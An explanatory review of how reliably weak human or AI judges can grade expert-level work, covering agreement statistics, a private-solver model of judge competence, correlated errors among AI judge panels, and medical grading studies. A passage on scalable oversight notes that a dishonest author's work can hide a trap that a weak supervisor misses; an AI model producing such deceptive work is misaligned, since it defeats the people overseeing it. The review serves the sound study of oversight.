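# How far a weak human or AI supervisor can be trusted to judge expert-level work

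## What it means to trust a judge

People often have to judge work they could not have produced themselves. Patients weigh a diagnosis, clients weigh a lawyer's opinion, and hospitals and companies now have to decide whether an AI system's answers are good enough to act on. Researchers in medicine, law and AI have studied how far such judgments deserve trust, mostly by comparing them with those of specialists.

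Suppose a small clinic wants to use an AI system to answer questions in nephrology, or kidney medicine. Some are simple, as when a patient with reduced kidney function asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Others are hard, such as which drug to try next when a biopsy shows inflammation that has not responded to treatment. Before it relies on the answers, the clinic wants somebody to check them. It could ask its patients, its family doctor, a nephrologist at a distant hospital, or a second AI model.

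All four would be judges, meaning people or AI systems that rate, rank, accept or reject a piece of work. The nephrologist is a domain expert, someone whose training and practice cover the specific question. The family doctor is a non-specialist professional, the patients are lay judges, and the second model is an AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to grade answers. A weak judge is one who could not reliably produce a correct answer to the question. Weakness therefore depends on the question as well as the person, so the family doctor is a competent judge of the ibuprofen answer but probably a weak judge of the biopsy answer. A weak judge may still be useful, since recognising a good answer can be easier than finding one, although the formal model in *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) assumes that a judge without an answer key can only grade by solving the question again.

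### Three situations

In the first situation, an expert exists but is expensive. The nephrologist could check every answer, but the clinic could not afford that for long. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies, describes expert annotation as slow and expensive, and gives this as a main reason why researchers turn to AI judges. The clinic can still pay for a few hours of the nephrologist's time to find out how often the cheaper judges are wrong.

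Elsewhere, only non-specialists are available. According to *Landscape of kidney replacement therapy provision in low- and lower-middle income countries*, the median low-income country has 0.3 nephrologists per million people and the median high-income country has 25.3, and even among high-income countries 51% report significant shortages. A clinic with no nephrologist to consult cannot test its family doctor against an expert, so it has to rely on evidence from other places about how well family doctors answer questions of this kind.

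The third situation, in which nobody available is competent, can arise even when specialists are present. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 doctors, three quarters of them nephrologists. Doctors working without AI had the right diagnosis among their first three in 37.2% of attempts, while the AI model GPT-5, working alone, did so in 77.1%. The cases were journal puzzles rather than ordinary patients. According to *REFINe-ing AI's Role in Nephrology Diagnosis* (2026), a commentary from the online journal club NephJC, two nephrologists had taken published cases and changed every sentence and number so that the model would not recognise them. But on questions like these, most nephrologists are weak judges too, and the AI under review may be more competent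 than the people judging it.

### Agreement and accuracy

Scoring a judge requires a reference standard, the verdict that a study treats as correct. It may come from experts, an answer key, a proof or a later outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines the term in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as "the best available method" for establishing whether a patient has a condition. The FDA adds that opinion and practice in the field determine which method counts as best, and that a reference standard can contain known errors.

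Accuracy is how often a judge's verdict matches the reference standard, while agreement is how often any two judges give the same verdict. They are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is identical. The FDA guidance shows what goes wrong with an example in which 51 of 220 people have a disease. A new test and an older, imperfect one give the same result for 211 people, or 95.9%. Both tests are wrong for 7 of those 211, and comparing only the two tests can't reveal these errors. Six of the 7 people have the disease but test negative on both.

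*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) points out that agreement within a panel of AI judges establishes reliability but not validity, because the judges may be consistently wrong. In *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) think this danger is greatest when the judge and the system under review share training data and design, because they then share gaps in knowledge too. Standard agreement scores cannot distinguish accurate grading from errors caused by those shared gaps.

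Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If the clinic's AI judge and its family doctor differ, either may be wrong, and a low agreement score could mean that the AI judge is the better one. The FDA guidance warns against sending only the disputed answers to an expert and correcting the record. In its example, this procedure raises apparent agreement from 95.9% to 99.5% but leaves all seven shared errors in place, and replacing the expert with a coin toss would also have raised the figure. The clinic's nephrologist should therefore see the disputed answers and a random sample of those on which the AI judge and the family doctor agree.

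### What the common scores measure

Two of the scores, sensitivity and specificity, come from diagnostic testing. If a judge's task is to catch wrong answers, sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and specificity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. (Some studies count a correct answer as the "positive" case, which swaps the two.) In the FDA example, the new test detects 44 of the 51 sick people, a sensitivity of 86.3%, and clears 168 of the 169 healthy ones, a specificity of 99.4%. The FDA reserves both terms for comparisons with a reference standard. When the comparison is with anything less, the results of the same calculations are called "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement".

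Overall percent agreement is simpler, and it has a problem with chance. Say that two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 AI answers. Both pass 82, both fail 2, and they split on the other 16, so they agree on 84%. Now imagine two reviewers who pass nine answers in ten at random without reading any. They would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and so agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the real reviewers have covered:

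kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. If each reviewer had passed 50 answers and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.68. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show this with two vets who graded the left eyes of 60 dogs. The vets agreed on 53, which gave a kappa of 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the agreed verdicts split almost evenly between yes and no, 53 agreements gave a kappa of 0.77. They also caution against scales that label ranges of kappa with words such as "fair" or "good",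 since the cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* says the effect can arise because one outcome really is very common or because at least one rater leans towards it. For the clinic, a low kappa might therefore mean that the AI system rarely makes mistakes or that the reviewers pass nearly everything, and kappa alone can't show which. It helps to calculate agreement separately for each verdict, by doubling the number of answers on which both reviewers gave that verdict and dividing by the total number of times the two of them gave it. The two reviewers above score 91% (164/180) on passes but 20% (4/20) on fails, which is the more worrying figure.

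Macro F1, a common measure in AI research, builds on the same idea. For each verdict, precision is how often the judge was right when giving it, and recall is how often the judge gave it to items that deserved it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the average of the verdicts' F1 scores, so the verdict "fail" counts as much as "pass" even if it is much rarer. If we treat the first reviewer's verdicts as correct, the second reviewer has an F1 of 0.91 on passes and 0.20 on fails, for a macro F1 of about 0.56.

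The macro F1 of 0.56 and the kappa of 0.11 describe the same verdicts, although the F1 looks far better. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that random verdicts can reach a macro F1 of 0.5 when there are two classes, so 0.56 is barely above guessing. A real study, *Healthier LLMs* (2026), reports a similar pair for one AI judge and one human reviewer, with a kappa of 0.06 and a macro F1 of 0.53. Opitz also found that two different formulas are called "macro F1", and they can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same data.

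The scores can rank judges in opposite orders. Suppose the first reviewer is still the reference, so 90 answers count as correct and 10 as wrong, and two more judges grade the same answers. One passes every answer, while the other, a severe judge, rejects 8 of the wrong answers and 18 of the correct ones.

| Judge | Percent agreement | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Kappa | Macro F1 |
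|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Second reviewer | 84% | 20% | 91% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Severe judge | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.35 | 0.66 |

The judge who passes everything ranks first by percent agreement but last by kappa and macro F1. If a missed error could injure a patient and a needless rejection only requires a phone call, the clinic should prefer the severe judge, even though that judge has the lowest percent agreement of the three.

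When a judge gives marks instead of verdicts, discrimination also matters. This is the ability to score correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher mark than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A judge who gives every correct answer 9 out of 10 and every incorrect answer 8 has an AUC of 1, but rejects nothing if the pass mark is 7. This judge is lenient but can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so raising the pass mark to 9 fixes the problem. Changing the pass mark wouldn't help if the judge gave every answer an 8, because correct and incorrect answers would still pass or fail together.

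Usefulness to the reader is another separate quality. Suppose the AI system tells the patient with the sore knee to avoid ibuprofen and take naproxen. The answer is clear and easy to act on, but naproxen belongs to the same class of painkillers and carries the same kind of risk to the kidneys. A correct answer in dense medical prose has the opposite problem, because the patient may not understand it. For this reason, researchers sometimes ask experts to judge some qualities and lay people to judge others. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), physicians rated AI answers for accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, while lay participants rated how easy the answers were to understand and act on, and how trustworthy they seemed. In *Comparison of artificial intelligence-generated and physician-generated patient education materials*, seven specialists scored leaflets on diabetic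 kidney disease for accuracy, completeness and safety, and 50 people with diabetes then assessed the two best, including how easy they were to understand. Patients are the best judges of whether they understood a leaflet, but their sense that an answer is trustworthy is weaker evidence that it is true.

### When the experts disagree

So far the reference standard has been a single settled verdict. But physicians who grade complex AI answers often disagree, and Li, Akhtar and colleagues treat that disagreement as a limit on how high an AI judge can score. Suppose two nephrologists agree on 75 of 100 answers. A judge who copies the first will match the second on only 75. On each of the 25 disputed answers, a pass or a fail matches one nephrologist and contradicts the other, so no judge can average more than 87.5% agreement with the two. A score of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without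 knowing how often the experts agreed with each other.

When experts disagree, studies usually settle on one verdict by majority vote or by adjudication, in which the experts discuss the case or pass it to a colleague. Either way, the final label doesn't show whether the panel was unanimous or split two to one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish three reasons why raters differ. They may read the item differently, their attention may lapse, or they may find two verdicts reasonable when the form allows only one.

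Answers that could reasonably pass or fail can distort the choice of a judge. Suppose nephrologists tend to fail borderline answers and an AI judge tends to pass them. A study will count these as disagreements, even though both regard the answers as borderline. A rival AI judge that tends to fail them, as the nephrologists do, will score higher even if it makes more mistakes on the clear cases. In an experiment on toxic online comments, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by the usual agreement scores led to one that performed 34% worse than the judge they chose after allowing for items with several reasonable ratings. Studies can allow for such items by having experts mark every verdict they would accept.

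### Scoring one answer, comparing two, applying a rubric

A judge's result also depends on the task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes the instructions for two common tasks. In one, an AI judge rates a single response from 0 to 100 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. In the other, it sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one. The judge needs a stable idea of what a score of 70 means to rate a response, but only has to notice a difference in quality to compare two.

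*PersEvalBench* (2026) shows how much it matters whether a judge scores responses separately or compares them directly. It tests whether AI judges can tell when a response makes proper use of what it has been told about a user. Five judges assessed the same 403 pairs of responses both ways. When they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, the better one got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs. When they compared the two directly, they chose correctly 89.0% of the time. Most of the gap comes from ties, which counted as failures and made up 35.9% of the separately scored pairs, more than the share in which the worse response scored higher. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the accuracy of separate scoring to about 81%, so the gain from comparison is closer to 8 points than 26.

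*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives a further reason to prefer comparison. When an AI judge scores work against a generic rubric, its bias towards particular systems puts a ceiling on reliability that extra test questions do not remove. Direct comparison nearly removes it, provided each pair is shown in both orders. Both orders are needed because the order can sway the choice. The judges in *PersEvalBench* picked the same response both times in 90.5% of pairs.

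A comparison cannot supply an absolute verdict. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, points out that a bare preference ranks one piece of work against others but gives no reasons and no grade that would still hold if the work were compared with something else. A family doctor might reliably pick the better of two answers about the biopsy even when both would harm the patient.

A rubric, a written list of criteria, breaks a hard question into smaller ones, so a judge who could not have written the answer can still check whether it mentions a certain blood test or warns against a certain drug. The judge then relies partly on the expertise of whoever wrote the list. Rubrics also introduce a bias in AI judges. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that choosing a score from a rubric works like a multiple-choice question, and that models favour options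 at particular positions in the list. Shuffling the options reduces this bias.

A rubric can also miss fundamental errors, as *SoK* notes, because its author has to foresee them. If the only item in the clinic's rubric for the sore knee is "warns against ibuprofen", an answer that gives that warning but recommends naproxen gets full marks.

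## When a judge who lacks the answer can tell right from wrong

A judge with no rubric or answer key still needs a standard to grade against. *Competence, Not Accuracy* starts from the simplest possibility, that the judge privately works out an answer and accepts whatever matches it. From this the paper derives a formula for how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones, given how often that judge could solve such questions alone. The formula was intended for AI judges, but it applies equally to human ones, such as a family doctor.

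### The private solver

The model rests on three assumptions:

- The judge reaches a private answer independently of the one under review, and is right with probability c, the judge's competence.
- A wrong private answer is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong answers, where k is the number of possible answers.
- The judge accepts the answer under review if it matches the private one, and otherwise rejects it.

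Suppose a family doctor checks an AI system's answers to four-option kidney questions and would get 60% of them right unaided, so k = 4 and c = 0.6. When the system is right, the doctor accepts its answer only if the doctor is also right, so the true acceptance rate is 0.6. When the system is wrong, the doctor accepts its answer only by making the same mistake. The doctor errs 40% of the time and spreads those errors evenly over the three wrong options, so the false acceptance rate is 0.4/3, or about 0.133.

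These two rates fix the judge's AUC. The correct answer in a pair comes out ahead if the judge accepts it and rejects the wrong one, and with ties counting as half that works out as:

AUC = (1 + true acceptance − false acceptance) / 2

Putting in c for true acceptance and (1 − c)/(k − 1) for false acceptance gives:

AUC = 1/2 + (ck − 1) / (2(k − 1))

For the doctor this is 1/2 + 1.4/6, or 0.733.

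The AUC is above one half only if c is greater than 1/k, the score expected from guessing. A judge with a competence of 0.25 on four-option questions accepts a quarter of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones, so the verdicts carry no information. Above the threshold, the AUC also depends on the number of options. At c = 0.6, it is 0.6 for yes-or-no questions and approaches (1 + c)/2, or 0.8, for free-text answers, because two people who err independently rarely write down the same wrong answer.

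Independent errors are a generous assumption, though. Two doctors who learned from the same textbook, or two AI models that trained on much the same data, will often pick the same wrong option. If r is the chance that the judge endorses a wrong answer, for whatever reason, the formula becomes:

AUC = (1 + c − r) / 2

The judge is now useful only if c exceeds r. Suppose a weaker doctor has a competence of 0.4, well above the threshold of 0.25. With independent errors, r is 0.2 and the AUC is 0.6. If the doctor makes the same mistake as the system every time both are wrong, r rises to 0.6 and the AUC drops to 0.4, worse than a coin toss. Competence above the threshold is therefore necessary for a judge to be useful, but not sufficient.

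### A weak judge against a strong system

How much a rejection means depends on the system's accuracy as well as the judge's competence. Bayes' rule combines the two, and the easiest way to apply it is to count cases. Suppose the doctor with a competence of 0.6 grades 1,000 answers from a system that is right half the time and 1,000 from one that is right 90% of the time.

| | System right 50% of the time | System right 90% of the time |
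|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 200 | 360 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 433 | 87 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 68% | 19% |
| Share of accepted answers that are correct | 82% | 98% |

The doctor is no worse at judging the better system, but that system makes so few errors that the doctor's own mistakes outnumber them, and about four in five of the doctor's rejections are wrong.

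Letting this doctor overrule the better system would therefore lower accuracy from 90% to 60%. A private solver accepts only answers that match their own, so replacing every rejected answer with the doctor's would leave the clinic with the doctor's answer every time. The rejections are still useful for choosing which answers to check further, because a rejected answer is about twice as likely to be wrong as an average one. If the clinic sent the 447 rejected answers to a nephrologist and used the other 553, only about 13 of the 553 would be wrong.

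In the nephrology trial described earlier, doctors scored 37.2% and GPT-5 scored 77.1%. For a rough estimate, we can treat these scores as accuracy on single free-text answers and assume independent errors. About a third of the doctors' rejections of GPT-5's answers would then be right.

A better system's mistakes can also be harder to catch than a worse one's, whereas the table treats them as equally easy to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then grade one another without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models carried an early slip through an otherwise orderly argument. Most judges accepted the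 great majority of correct solutions, so when they misjudged a strong system's work, it was typically because they missed an error. The private-solver model predicts that a judge of middling competence would be less lenient than this.

When a judge is far too weak for the questions, the answers it trusts can be right less often than the rest. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defended its answers to very hard exam questions while a second model challenged them, and the procedure marked some answers as high-confidence. When the weak model Haiku 4.5 did the challenging, the high-confidence answers were right 15.2% of the time, 7.1 percentage points less often than the rest. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the pair, the high-confidence answers were right 27.9 points more often than the rest. The paper attributes the Haiku result to the model challenging answers it vaguely recognised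 and accepting those it could not evaluate at all.

### What a panel adds

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take the majority answer. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are (0.7³ = 0.343) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78.4%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. On a question with two possible answers, a majority of independent voters who are each more likely right than wrong becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. Three independent judges who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

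If the three better judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one judge. Keeping the judges apart does not prevent shared mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another may still share evidence, concepts and methods, which correlates their votes. Three family doctors who learned the same outdated guideline will give the same outdated answer even if they have never met. On such questions each doctor is more likely to be wrong than right, so adding a fourth and fifth makes a wrong majority more likely.

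*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) gives a formula for judges whose votes are partly correlated. It assumes that each question has its own probability q of being judged correctly, and that q follows a beta distribution whose mean is the judges' overall accuracy. The more correlated the votes are, the more q varies between questions, so nearly all the judges get the same questions right and the same ones wrong. With a correlation of 0.4, three judges who are each 70% accurate reach only about 72% by voting, losing most of the gain they would get if their votes were independent.

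That correlation is realistic for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

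This number cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however many such models are added to the panel. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Methods that weight the judges, including one that infers each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

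Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings. Kohli's reference standard was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those people disagreed on most. But the panel also had only about two effective votes in three other tests, including one in which the judges chose the better of two responses.

### Why easy questions flatter a judge

A judge can also get a good AUC without reading the answers. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and the AI system correctly answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. The judge reads only the question and gives every answer 8 out of 10 if the question is easy and 4 if it is hard. Three quarters of the correct answers then get an 8, compared with an eighth of the wrong ones. The AUC is 0.81, even though the judge can't tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

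As a remedy, *Competence, Not Accuracy* proposes collecting several answers to each question and comparing correct answers only with wrong answers to the same question. The judge who scores by difficulty then gives both answers in each comparison the same score, so the AUC falls to 0.5. The method needs questions that the system sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it doesn't work for a test that asks each question once.

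When the AI model Claude Sonnet judged answers to factual questions in the paper's tests, the correction lowered its AUC from 0.855 across all questions to 0.735 within questions. The paper then compared measured AUCs with the formula's ceiling, taking the share of questions each judge could solve alone as its competence. A second Claude model, Haiku, wrote all the answers and also served as a judge.

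| Task | Judge | Solved alone | Ceiling on AUC | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, 5 options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate-level science, 4 options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735* |
| Graduate-level science, 4 options | Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794* |

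*Across questions, because the researchers collected only one answer to each.

In mathematics, Sonnet solved only slightly more than the 20% that guessing would give, and its verdicts were no better than chance. Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet but was much worse at judging the answers, which Haiku itself had written. Solving the correlated-errors formula for r gives 0.365, almost exactly Haiku's error rate on those questions. We would expect this if Haiku endorsed nearly every mistake it had made, although random noise in its scores would also lower the AUC.

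Haiku exceeded the ceiling on the science questions. The authors note that this result isn't corrected for difficulty, and that seeing a candidate answer may have helped Haiku more than the solving test could measure. Both explanations are plausible, but they make the formula hard to refute on tests of this kind.

Four judges from other developers showed a similar pattern, with AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57 in mathematics and from 0.67 to 0.80 on the factual questions. These figures also lack the correction, and two of the four judges exceed the ceiling on the factual questions. In science, two small models each solved well over a quarter of the four-option questions but still judged answers at chance level. The evidence therefore looks stronger for the threshold than for the exact curve.

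Anyone applying the threshold has to measure competence honestly. Sonnet scored 84.0% on the science questions when the researchers excluded those on which it ran out of space before answering, and 62.6% when they counted those as failures. It scored 54.7% on a newer set of similar questions, which it was less likely to have seen in training.

In the same paper, judges also accepted or rejected proposed changes to an AI system's written instructions. In mathematics, the system's final score was 0.238 with a judge that had failed the AUC test, compared with 0.350 with random decisions. On factual questions, a judge that had passed accepted no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the useful ones, and the system finished no better than with random decisions. These results are only suggestive because each condition had just two or three runs.

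### When checking is easier than solving

Zhou and colleagues read the reasoning that AI judges wrote before each verdict and found that the judges often solved the problem themselves for comparison. When judges wrongly rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of the rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) suggests that judges rely on their own solutions even when they have a reference answer. After the reference answers were deliberately swapped, AI judges often failed to follow the new ones when these conflicted with what the models had learned in training.

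But 39.1% leaves most of the wrongful rejections unexplained, and *Competence, Not Accuracy* does not claim that every judge must re-solve every problem. It excludes tasks where the judge has a rubric, outside evidence or a quick local check. If an answer works out a drug dose and the units don't cancel, the family doctor can reject it without knowing the right dose. One false step invalidates a proof, and a reader may spot it without being able to write a valid proof.

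*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on competition-level proofs that people had already graded. The smaller models were at most about 10% less accurate than the leading ones, but up to about 25% less consistent when they graded the same proof again. Better instructions closed the gap, and Qwen3.5-35B then performed as well as the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a problem with grading partial proofs. A grader that finds a gap may not know whether it is trivial or fatal, because that depends on whether anybody can fill it. A promising new idea can even lower the mark by exposing new difficulties. Proofs in a formal language such as Lean avoid this problem, since a computer can check every step mechanically.

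Sources can help as much as proof steps. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three AI judges the same texts with and without the source documents the texts relied on. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, this equals the AUC. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the source it scored far lower than the cheapest did with it.

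In one example, an AI assistant asked about the cost of adding a second floor to a house replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give enough information to say. A judge who saw only this cautious reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. The judge flagged the error after seeing the passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot.

In another of their tests, the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of the judge's ability to find errors, so the judge does not need to read everything. But the source has to be the right one. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The method also tests only whether an answer is faithful to its source. A family doctor could use it to check that a kidney guideline recommends the drug an AI system says it does, but an answer that faithfully repeated an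 outdated guideline would pass.

### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made a much broader claim in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed training AI systems on people's evaluations of the results, and assumed that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce it. If so, people could train systems to do things they cannot do themselves. They acknowledged that evaluation loses this advantage on yes-or-no questions, and the private-solver formula gives the same result, because with two options the AUC is c. They argued that asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to write.

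*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay defending OpenAI's plans for supervising AI, makes the fullest case that people can judge work they couldn't do themselves. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. The essay's most relevant example is peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, and separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. On that assumption, the kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, would be about 0.39. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right.

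The essay also appeals to computer science, where most experts believe that P ≠ NP. Roughly, this means that some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but that no method can find quickly. Critics reply that the argument is close to circular, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing. For example, anybody can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will.

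Defenders of the claim reply that in practice a supervisor need not accept arbitrary work. A client who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This works well when the author is honest, but a dishonest author's program may look simple and contain a trap, and the client will see no reason to return it. The OpenAI essay concedes much of this, noting that work designed to deceive may be far harder to evaluate, and that rewriting a piece of code could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. It adds that ordinary evaluation fails for nutritional supplements, since buyers without a laboratory can't tell what the pills contain.

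Part of the disagreement comes from treating two advantages as one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates them. Some problems take less computation to check than to solve. On questions of fact, the advantage is that people recognise a name more easily than they recall it. A family doctor may recognise the right drug for resistant kidney inflammation without being able to name it unprompted. But recognition depends on having learned the fact, so it helps little with a drug the doctor has never heard of. A computational check can work for somebody who knows nothing about how to find the solution, provided the answer comes with something to check. Critics and defenders also have different standards in mind. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one if the reviewer may miss some errors, but perhaps not if the reviewer must find them all. Defenders add that a judge who would never find a flaw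 alone may still recognise it once somebody points it out, which is the idea behind using debate and critique to help weak judges.

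## How specialists and generalists differ when grading medical images and biopsies

Medicine offers unusually direct evidence on competence, the central quantity in the private-solver model, because for decades researchers have given generalists and specialists the same eye photographs and biopsy slides to grade. The readers in these studies grade from scratch rather than check someone else's work, so the results show how often they are right unaided.

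### Two grading scales

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Readers usually grade it from a photograph of the back of the eye, on a five-step scale of none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. A working group of 31 specialists published the scale in 2003 as a simpler alternative to an elaborate research system, according to *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2022). An eye is graded mild if its only damage is microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the vessel walls. A small bleed can make it moderate, and in proliferative disease new vessels grow. Screening programmes commonly refer patients from moderate upwards, so whether a reader identifies a spot as a microaneurysm or a bleed can decide whether the patient sees an eye doctor.

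To grade prostate cancer, a pathologist examines how far the tumour's glands have lost their normal structure and assigns patterns, now numbered 3 to 5. The Gleason score adds the most common pattern to a second one, as in 4 + 3 = 7. Pathologists now also sort the scores into five grade groups (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2026, *The PAR dataset*). Group 1 is 3 + 3, group 2 is 3 + 4, group 3 is 4 + 3, group 4 covers scores of 8, and group 5 covers 9 and 10. The grade helps decide whether a man has surgery, radiotherapy or only monitoring.

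### How adjudication produces a reference standard

Neither scale comes with an answer key, so researchers usually ask specialists to supply one. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retinal specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs, then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until all three accepted one grade.

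Discussion among the specialists changed 113 of the grades that a simple majority vote would have given, raising 97 of them. Working alone, the specialists detected between 74% and 82% of the cases graded moderate or worse in the final standard. Their majority vote detected 88%, and they identified the remaining cases, about one in eight, only through discussion.

Some of these changes corrected oversights, such as missing a microaneurysm or mistaking dust on the lens for one. Others came about because the specialists found grey areas in the official definitions and agreed on more precise ones. They said afterwards that they had been more exacting than in everyday practice. An adjudicated grade therefore depends partly on the panel's conventions as well as on the state of the eye.

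Three ophthalmologists who were not retinal specialists graded the same photographs. Individually, they detected 75% to 76% of the moderate or worse cases, only slightly fewer than the individual specialists, who had an advantage because they had helped write the standard. In this small sample, the gap between a single reader and a panel was larger than the gap between a generalist and a specialist.

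### Readers of retinal photographs

Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so its national screening programme relies on regional graders. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared 13 of them with a Google algorithm on 25,326 photographs. Seven were general ophthalmologists and six were nurses or technicians, and each graded only the photographs from one region.

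The graders detected 73% of the moderate or worse cases, compared with 97% for the algorithm. Their specificity was slightly better, at 98% against the algorithm's 96%. Individual graders' sensitivity ranged from 41% to 91%, although some of that spread may reflect differences between regions. Even among photographs showing severe or proliferative disease, the graders failed to refer 12%, while the algorithm failed to refer 3%.

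These figures overstate the sensitivity of both the graders and the algorithm. Two retinal specialists adjudicated the photographs on which the grader and the algorithm disagreed about moderate or worse disease, taking turns to revise their grades after seeing each other's comments. If they still differed after three rounds, a senior specialist decided. But they checked only about 5% of the photographs on which the grader and the algorithm agreed, and the study took the agreed grade as correct for the rest. This is close to the shortcut that the FDA warns against. The grader and the algorithm had both graded roughly 23,500 photographs as below the referral level, so even a low error rate among these would mean hundreds of missed cases. When the researchers extrapolated from the checked sample, the graders' sensitivity fell to 61% and the algorithm's to 86%.

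The study did not test how well a single retinal specialist would have done. In Krause's study, specialists individually scored 74% to 82%, though on different photographs and against a different panel. The Thai graders may therefore have been closer to an ordinary specialist than to the standard used to score them.

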